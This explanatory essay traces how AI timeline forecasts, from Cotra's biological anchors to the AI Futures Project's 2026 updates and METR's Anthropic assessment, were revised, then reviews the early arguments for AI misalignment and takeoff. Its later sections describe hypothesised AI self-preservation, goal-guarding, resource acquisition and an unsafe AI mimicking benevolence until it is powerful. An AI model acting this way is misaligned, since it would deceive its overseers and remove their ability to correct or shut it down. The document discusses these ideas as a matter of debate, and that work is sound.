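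A forecaster who decides this date is wrong can change the model in five ways. She can correct the data. If AI already completes two-hour tasks, for example, arrival is 38 months away. She can change a parameter, and a doubling time of four months would put arrival 29 months away. She can raise the threshold to tasks that take a working year, which would give 66 months. She can change the structure so that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which would give 32 months. Or she can change the question, by forecasting a different milestone or by assuming that no government slows the work down. Changing the question can move a published date even if nobody has learned anything new about AI.

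Serious timeline models give each input a range instead of a single number. A computer draws a value from each range, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting spread of dates is the forecast.

### Biological Anchors

The best-known timeline model of the early 2020s was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotra measured progress by the computation used to train an AI, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of that year, took about 10²³ FLOP. Better algorithms can get the same result from less computation, so she multiplied the computation by the gains in efficiency to get *effective compute*.

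Nobody knew how much computation an AI would need to match people, so Cotra based several possible thresholds on biology. One came from the computing capacity of the human brain, and another from the total computation done by animal brains during the evolution that produced it. She also varied how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. She then weighted the thresholds by plausibility and estimated when developers could afford to reach them, with a median in the 2050s.

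By 2022 Ajeya Cotra had moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040, partly because she had settled on a lower bar, AI that could automate AI research. In 2023 Tom Davidson changed the model's structure by adding the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

Even 2043 now looks late to most forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to one parameter, using a comparison by John Crox with data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew about 10.7-fold. (Confusingly, 3.6 is also Epoch's figure for growth in the computation alone, before any gain from algorithms.)

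How much this matters depends on the distance still to cover, which was roughly twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10¹². At 3.6-fold a year that takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years. At 10.7-fold it takes 12. The same sum separates the two mistakes:

| Growth assumed | Computation, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years to cover 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 22 |
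| Only computation corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 18 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 12 |

This leaves out most of the real model, including the spread of thresholds, so it doesn't reproduce a median in the 2050s. But when Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's full version, the result was 2030.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress proved too low, and she had warned readers that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition programs released between 2012 and 2019. They found that the computation needed to match the 2012 program had halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate for her own model because she reasoned that researchers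 could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but could not yet do so for an AI that would transform the world. The adjustment was sensible, but she should have raised the rate instead. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the easy gains, and matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task.

Using the paper's rate unchanged would have cut the sum from 22 years to 18. The rest of the error about algorithms came from using old image classifiers as evidence about frontier models.

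### What the critics of Biological Anchors got right

The thresholds, which many readers criticized, have little effect on the estimate. The evolutionary threshold was certainly odd, since it counted only nematode worms and treated all other animals as negligible. But the highest and lowest thresholds roughly cancelled, and keeping only the threshold for a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimate. A tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by less than two years at the slower growth rate and about one year at the faster, while an error in the growth rate compounds every year.

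Yudkowsky rejected the whole method because he didn't trust the anchors and expected some new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He added that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first. Astral Codex Ten points out that this new kind of AI has not appeared and progress has stayed fairly smooth, so Yudkowsky was right that the forecast date was too late but wrong about why. He deserves some credit for that, but less than if he had also identified the cause.

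A blogger called Nostalgebraist came closer, arguing that the elaborate model rested on one or two guesses. He named Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation, as the main one, which turned out not to matter much. But he also remarked in passing that the forecast for algorithms depended on a single paper about image classifiers. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the testing organisation Apollo Research, predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for quantities that should have had ranges. He had two more years of data than she did, but he was right about both, since the model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median.

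### Time horizons and the model behind AI 2027

By 2025 forecasters had a measure of ability itself. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) compared AI models with people who had done the same tasks, mostly in software, and measured each task's length by how long people took. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Models of the time nearly always succeeded at tasks that took people less than 4 minutes and seldom succeeded at those that took over 4 hours. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every 7 months.

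The AI Futures Project used these measurements in one of the two models it published with AI 2027 in April 2025. The model estimated when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, meaning an AI that could do a research engineer's coding far faster and more cheaply than a person. It started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland set the time horizon required for a superhuman coder at 10 years, and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic set it at 1.5 months. Each gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth and 40% to *superexponential* growth, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. The model then moved the arrival date earlier to account for AI helping with the research.

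In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal added up the doubling times on the superexponential curve. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so even infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon before the end of 2028, whatever time horizon it starts from.

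On the superexponential curve, the forecast depends little on the data. Going from 15-minute tasks to tasks of ten working years requires about 16 doublings. That takes 73 months at a constant 4.5 months per doubling, and 37 months on the superexponential curve. If AI in early 2025 could only manage 15-nanosecond tasks, which are sixty billion times shorter, the superexponential curve would still reach ten-working-year tasks in 45 months, just eight months later. A Reddit user who tried the nanosecond start in the group's own code got a forecast that still peaked in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

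The model also included no uncertainty in the 10%, even though it was one of the numbers that most affected the results, and little evidence was offered for it. One argument for it was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this counted against the 10%, because shorter delays make progress look faster than it is, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

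Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 reward for finding mistakes, but stood by their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. No data existed on several of the most important factors, and they thought it better to estimate these by judgement than to leave them out. They called the model the least bad one available and invited others to do better. Lifland had never fully believed it. His models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he allowed for the models being flawed.

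titotal was right about the structure. A curve that gives nearly the same date for a starting point sixty billion times lower expresses a belief about the date more than it draws one from measurements. He was also reasonably wary of the recent speed-up in time horizons, which might have been a blip, but that doubt has not aged as well. The fast growth continued into 2026.

### The move to later dates

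In July 2025, METR published a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, with AI use randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

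The trial affected timelines because the AI 2027 model relied on AI speeding up research well before it could take over the coding. Lifland moved his median for artificial general intelligence from 2031 to 2033 that month, citing the trial and corrections to the model. The December replacement, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than its predecessor, largely because the group now expected smaller speed-ups before that point. One author said on the AI Futures Project blog that his own date had moved about two years, from 2027 to 2029. He was eager for real data on such speed-ups so that he could check the model's predictions about them.

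The new model first estimates when AI will automate coding, then when it will acquire *research taste* (the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running), and finally how fast the resulting AIs will improve themselves. Its forecasts still depend heavily on whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. When one reader assumed that every doubling was equally hard, the model forecast an Automated Coder only in 2042.

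METR's trial soon stopped being a good guide to the present. METR (2026) reported in February that when it tried to repeat the trial, more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who remained were probably the ones AI helped least. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. The raw results suggested a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low and called its data very weak evidence for how much had changed.

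### April and August 2026

The first reversal came in April, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon tests, and new AI models had continued the fast trend. Both men shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5.

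Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from 3 years to 1, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change rested on his impression of one AI, unlike the faster doubling time, which came from measurements that others can check. If the time horizon doubles every 4 months, a threshold three times lower brings the date forward by about 6 months, a sizeable part of his total move of a year and a half or less.

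Even the measurements were uncertain for long tasks. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its new tests that take 8 hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A working year is about seven doublings beyond that. Most of the data come from one collection of tasks, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that about a third of those tasks have public solutions, which the AI models may have seen in training.

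But the speed-up also appeared outside METR's tasks. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress in three of the four measures it examined, apparently because models were being trained to reason at length before answering. *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the old trend, but forecast that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

By August the group had stopped relying on time horizons alone. Lifland and colleagues explained that nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to set the threshold, the leading AI company's revenue and the uplift that coders get from AI. They preferred uplift, and the simplest version of that method takes three inputs, which Kokotajlo estimated as a current uplift of 2 times, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of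 20 times for the Automated Coder. The doubling time applies to uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means no help. That quantity has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

Small changes to the inputs make a large difference here too. The group calculated from surveys of Anthropic's staff that uplift minus 1 might be doubling every 3.5 months. Combined with the 4x uplift from the April survey, that rate would bring the date forward to about the end of May 2027. An uplift of 1.2x, the top of METR's raw range, would delay it to spring 2029 even with Kokotajlo's doubling time.

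There were good reasons to distrust the survey. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and the developers in the 2025 trial had been wrong even about whether AI helped them. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought AI was very unlikely to be as useful to Anthropic as having every employee work four times as fast. If he had believed it was, he would have shortened his timelines radically.

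Kokotajlo's three methods gave very similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three. The group said that it had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but might still have been biased towards its existing views.

From the August post on, the forecasts also assumed that development would go as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Some of the forecasters had already been assuming this, while others had hardly thought about it. Excluding futures in which governments or companies slow development should make the dates earlier, so part of any change between April and August could come from the new definition. Under this assumption, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, with an 80% range from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's was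 January 2030, with a range from June 2027 to October 2070.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the real-world data on speed-ups in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its researchers had spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Progress on this index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

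METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. Staff who used the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports several reasons for caution. The index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic could remove confidential material from the report and took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown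 calls, research group says* reports that one of the company's founders said publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a road map. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed on some points.

Five days later the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's report to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have (four fifths of the rise from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7). This is a much bigger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computers for experiments, which faster staff don't supply. The group estimated that this put the acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

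Less than three months earlier, the probability of an acceleration that large by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive.

The new forecasts mainly concern the *Superhuman AI Researcher*. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI, and it demands more than the Automated Coder, which only has to replace software engineers. All the forecasters now expected it in 2027, again assuming no deliberate slowdown. They tried several methods:

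| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
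| Keep only the August model's runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of these draw on data from a single company, so their agreement is again weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent rows would be. The last method applies Bayes' rule to simulations by discarding every run that failed to show the acceleration and taking the date from the few that did. That works if the model has the right structure and only its inputs were uncertain. If the acceleration has a cause that the model leaves out, the remaining runs match reality by accident, and there is little reason to trust their later predictions. The group also tried requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May, which gave later dates.

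The group looked for its mistake in both the model's inputs and its structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. Its results contain two clues. In the runs that matched METR's estimate, AI usually had about as much research taste as a median human researcher by September 2026, which was more than the group had expected. The group also concluded that recent points on the capabilities index had each added more uplift than earlier ones.

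### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians

The longest record covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which demands more than either of the other two milestones because it extends to virtually all mental work. These are the medians that AI Futures Project collected, followed by the approximate effect of the April 2026 update:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
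| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

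Kokotajlo's first two entries are guesses based on the 30% and then 40% chance he gave to human-level AI by 2040. His 2030 figure was for a "point of no return", which might come before or after AGI, so his apparent jump of twenty years during 2020 is partly due to answering a different question. Lifland's 2060 was roughly a date he shared with another forecaster. Lifland was wary of earlier dates because people who go into AI safety tend to expect AI soon already. He moved to 2050 after badly underestimating progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

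The 2026 forecasts for the other milestones moved faster:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

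Kokotajlo's AGI median of December 2030 and his later "2027" are dates for different events, so the gap of more than three years between them is not a revision of a single forecast. In November, the forecasters put the probability of AGI itself arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

### Responsive or unstable

In 2025 the group moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier, so at least its revisions haven't all gone in one direction. It gave reasons each time, most of them new evidence. Kokotajlo's medians for AGI have also been steadier than the headlines about them suggest, since every one he gave from November 2020 to April 2026 falls between 2027 and the end of 2030. He and Lifland use the same model with different inputs, and in January 2026 their forecasts were four years apart, more than either had moved in the year before.

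A rough test can show whether a forecaster's probabilities change too much. Because a consistent forecaster's expected change is zero, the squares of all her changes until the question is settled should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p), where p is her starting probability. If she starts at 50%, that is 0.25. Kokotajlo's medians imply that his probability of AGI by the end of 2029 was above 50% in April 2025, exactly 50% in August, a little lower in January 2026 and a little higher in April. Even if each of those changes was as large as 10 points, their squares add up to only 0.03, so his reversals up to April 2026 look like ordinary responses to news.

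November's revision was much larger. Suppose Lifland had given a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 a 20% chance in August and a 60% chance in November. The square of that change is 0.16, which equals the total of squared changes that a forecaster starting at 20% should expect before the question resolves. Good forecasters are sometimes greatly surprised, but a change of that size suggests either that the news was extraordinary or that the old forecast was too confident.

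Other people were surprised too, which counts in the group's favour. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz thinks the surprise was less excusable than this suggests, because Anthropic had published an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report, and the companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work. His *Quickly, There's No Time* argues that forecasters should have made many of these changes months earlier, and that some are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little under 50%.

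He has a point about the delay, though it is easier to see in hindsight. The companies have an interest in sounding successful, and people had little trust in surveys of their staff. Then in November, outsiders with access to the data confirmed the acceleration, which justified a large revision even though most of the evidence remained secret.

The model deserves more criticism than the forecasters. The December 2025 revision moved its dates back, largely by lowering the speed-up expected before full automation. Within a year, that speed-up had become the quantity the model underestimated most. The revision had used METR's trial of experienced programmers with early-2025 tools as a guide to what AI would do inside a leading company, much as Cotra had relied on image classifiers. The 4% shouldn't be read too literally, because METR's estimate is uncertain. If the true acceleration was 1.3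 times and AI caused four fifths of the increase, AI alone accounted for a speed-up of only about 1.24 times, which would have been far less surprising. But if 1.7 is about right, the model was wrong about the process at the centre of its forecast, for reasons that are not yet known.

Until they do, the 2027 dates depend mostly on recent trends continuing, and less on an understanding of what drives those trends. The dates will be tested soon, since the filtered model's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. If nothing like one exists by summer 2027, that will be only moderate evidence against the method, because a median leaves a 50% chance of a later date.

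## Revising predictions that AI will pursue unintended goals

People who agree on when AI will take over AI research can still disagree about whether to fear it. Much of that disagreement concerns *misalignment*, which means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The best-known argument for expecting misalignment dates from before 2013, when there was no general-purpose AI to test it on. People can now test it on language models, but readers disagree about what the original essays predicted.

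### The early threat model

Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to shape the argument. Roughly, they thought that AI's abilities might jump suddenly, that its goals would be hard to specify, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to seek power.

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, written for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) explained why AI ability might jump. An AI that is good at AI research can improve itself, and the improved version can find further improvements. Researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work, but Yudkowsky and colleagues thought the gains from self-improvement would probably outweigh this difficulty. They also believed that software was holding AI back, so by the time someone wrote the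 right program, there might be enough computers to run many fast copies of it. An AI might then go far beyond human ability before anyone had developed adequate safety measures.

The outcome depends heavily on the balance between the two effects. Suppose doubling an AI's research ability doubles the speed of its research, but the next doubling takes *c* times as much work. Each doubling then takes *c* ÷ 2 times as long as the last. If *c* is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 9, 6.75 and about 5 months, and infinitely many would take only 48 months in total, much like the superexponential curve in the first AI 2027 model. If *c* is 3, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. This model is too simple, but people who agree that the feedback loop exists can clearly still disagree about whether it leads to an explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion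 Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side write down its curves formally and state which versions history had already refuted.

Yudkowsky described the difficulty of specifying goals in a 2007 essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He imagined an Outcome Pump, a machine that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre. An explosion that throws her out would satisfy the wish, but the user also wanted her alive and unhurt, along with many other things nobody thinks to mention.

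Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued for two general claims. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant AI could care only about counting grains of sand. His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. These include staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring technology and resources. Even an AI that wanted to make exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to recheck its count.

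### What the authors committed themselves to

All of this was mainly about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Readers naturally drew conclusions about weaker systems too, and these often went further than the texts:

| Part of the argument | What readers took it to predict about earlier AI | What the authors wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Weak AI would matter little until one project pulled far ahead | An intelligence explosion "may be sudden" |
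| Goals are hard to specify | AI would misunderstand requests or take them too literally | Human values are very complicated, and AI may have to learn them from people |
| Any goal can go with any intelligence | Advanced AI would have bizarre goals | Such AI is possible, and probably easier to build than AI with human values |
| Power helps with most goals | Every capable AI would resist shutdown and gather resources | Many highly intelligent agents would, but weak agents or those with strong rivals might not |
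| Unsafe AI may look safe | Good behaviour by early AI would prove nothing | Unsafe AI "might actively mimic safe benevolence" until it is powerful |

Neither paper states that a superintelligence would fail to understand people, that chatbots would turn on their users, or that the danger would arrive by a given year. Bostrom added that his orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that convergent aims don't make an agent's particular actions easy to predict.

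Those qualifications make the early model hard to refute, but some of its more specific claims have held up poorly. Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would need new insight. According to the Epoch AI figures given earlier, however, more computation has contributed slightly more than better algorithms to the recent growth in effective compute. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI that counts sand than one with human-like values. Developers instead built their first general-purpose AI by training it on enormous amounts of human writing, and it talks much like a person. Bostrom could reply that the way an AI talks doesn't reveal its final goals, but few readers in 2012 would have expected human-like conversation to come first.

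### The takeoff debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects an argument that Hanson and Yudkowsky began on a blog in 2008. Robin Hanson, an economist, expected growth to speed up as it had after the inventions of farming and industry, through many innovations that spread between competing groups. He thought any single project was unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a small team might find the right design and that its AI could then improve itself without much outside help.

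Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later argued for gradual progress and proposed a way to measure it. His *Arguments about fast takeoff* defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year (2^¼ ≈ 1.19). At a more ordinary 3%, doubling takes 23 years, so Christiano's slow takeoff would still be the fastest economic growth in history. Bostrom had used the same terms differently. In his definitions, quoted by AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

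Christiano argued that people will have very powerful AI before they have incredibly powerful AI, and will use the earlier systems to transform the economy. Yudkowsky expected weaker AI to have little effect on economic growth before some system became capable enough to kill everyone. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff, which Yudkowsky expected, about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

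Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement they could settle sooner. In a 2022 post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. If that met the terms of the bet, which one commenter doubted, Yudkowsky's forecast scored at least one bit better than Christiano's, because he had given the outcome at least twice the probability.

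Yudkowsky deserves credit for the bet, but we learn very little about sudden jumps from its result. As Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out, the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. AI therefore won the medal early without any leap in ability. The bet had mostly tested how soon AI would win it. Christiano's views on timing and on smooth progress had been easy to confuse because he expected progress to be both slow to arrive and gradual.

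His economic measure has a similar weakness. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* notes that AI could develop steadily and still have little effect on total output until it was nearly transformative. Suppose AI makes up 1% of the economy and grows tenfold a year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total output goes from 100 to 112 to 205 in two years. The economy completes its first four-year doubling only about two months before its first one-year doubling, so whether this steady growth counts as a slow takeoff depends on whether the four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins.

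Gradual progress can still be alarmingly fast. In Tom Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

The record to late 2026 looks more like Hanson's and Christiano's predictions about how AI would develop than Yudkowsky's. Large companies have built the leading systems with enormous amounts of computation, and in the February 2026 grading of AI 2027 the top American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals. AI has begun to speed up AI research, as Yudkowsky expected, but this began while people were still directing the research. METR could therefore measure the acceleration at Anthropic. Forecasters would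 have had no such warning if AI had contributed almost nothing until one program suddenly improved itself.

Christiano's economic prediction may still fail. World output in 2026 was growing far more slowly than the 19% a year needed to double it in four years, and if AI takes over AI research in 2027, there may not be time for a four-year doubling first. Yudkowsky also expected his jump to happen once AI could do its own research, and no AI company had reached that point. Anyone who expected weaker AI to be unimportant, or a small team to build the decisive system, should have changed their mind by now. But the feedback loop is only starting, and growth that starts gradually can still become very steep, as in the example where each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last.

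### Understanding values and caring about them

Many people concluded from chatbots that specifying goals had turned out to be easy. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, made a more careful version of this case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He granted that nobody at MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values, and that MIRI had always thought it would be hard to make one care about those values. But he argued that MIRI had also expected difficulty with a step between understanding and caring.

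One step in alignment is to produce something people can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. An AI that understands human values perfectly might not help with this, because it could lie or stay silent. Barnett claimed that OpenAI's GPT-4 could visibly make such judgements about as well as an ordinary person, and usually did what people meant when they gave it instructions. He concluded that, even if GPT-4 doesn't care about anyone, MIRI's writers should think alignment is somewhat easier than they used to.

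He had good evidence that they had worried about this step. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene fairly realistic for fictional AI. An AI that reliably stops when the cauldron is full is at least some evidence against that picture.

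Yudkowsky answered that critics had misread his parable about the Outcome Pump, which isn't an AI and doesn't misunderstand anyone. The parable was about how much information has to get into a system's *preferences* before the system can safely have great power. He used 13,333 bits as an example, equivalent to that many yes-or-no answers, and said that anything between a hundred and a billion would raise much the same problem. A superintelligence would obviously know all the answers, he argued, but it is possible to know exactly what someone wants without wanting it too.

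An AI can know what people value without sharing those values, so the popular argument that a chatbot's good answers about ethics show that it has good values fails. This doesn't fully answer Barnett, who had asked whether a usable source of human judgement makes the remaining work easier. In the discussion under Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, one sceptic replied that people could always have told an AI to phone a stranger and ask what's good, and that this wouldn't have solved anything. Others objected that a stranger is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can share the AI's knowledge and follow its reasoning. That seems to be an advantage, although a developer would still have to make the AI act on the advice.

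The timing of these abilities is a bigger problem for the early model. Several critics argued that MIRI had expected AI to understand human concepts only around the time it became dangerous, too late for anyone to use that understanding in training. In 2010 Yudkowsky approved of a remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, later admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and that this had changed some of their models. This was a proper revision, but it would have been more useful if they had also worked out what it implied for their estimates of the danger.

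Yudkowsky eventually said that the central role of language models had made him slightly more optimistic, because developers might be able to make an AI think in readable English. But the success of deep learning in general had made him much more pessimistic, because nobody can see how such systems reach their answers. He also thought that a safe AI would need goals that people don't have, such as accepting correction and having little impact, and that training data therefore wouldn't teach them. A critic replied that people write about those goals too, so a language model can learn what they mean. Both may be right, since a model could learn what a goal means without adopting it.

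A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording but kept his conclusion. He restated it as a claim about behaviour, saying that many people around 2015 expected an AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, and that language models don't usually do that. This version is much easier to test because it doesn't require knowing what goes on inside the model.

Some participants proposed their own tests. Vojta Kovarik, who agreed with MIRI that the hard part is making powerful AI care *robustly*, said he would change his mind if developers could make a model that resists every attempt to talk it out of its rules, without extra filters on its inputs or outputs. Someone replying to Yudkowsky in 2024 asked whether he would give up his theory if an AI as able as the top 1% of people could do remote jobs and pursue coherent goals for months, and still did what its users intended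 and let them shut it off. The question was fair because people could check both the ability and the behaviour before any superintelligence existed.

### The charge that nobody can test the theory

Barnett was less patient by November 2025, when he, Erdil and Besiroglu compared the case for AI catastrophe to theology in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an obvious interest in whether that case is accepted. Their main target was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Yudkowsky and Soares had just published. It argues that AI trained by anything like current methods will have alien preferences and will eventually kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

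Barnett and colleagues accept that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence, but they argue that a theory about training methods should have implications for systems already trained with those methods. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would make them friendly, and then said their theory had been compatible with both all along.

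The book argues that a chatbot's friendliness is little evidence of what it wants, because developers train the model repeatedly until it sounds friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss anyone's good behaviour this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could have many motives, including mass poisoning, but nobody takes that one seriously without specific evidence.

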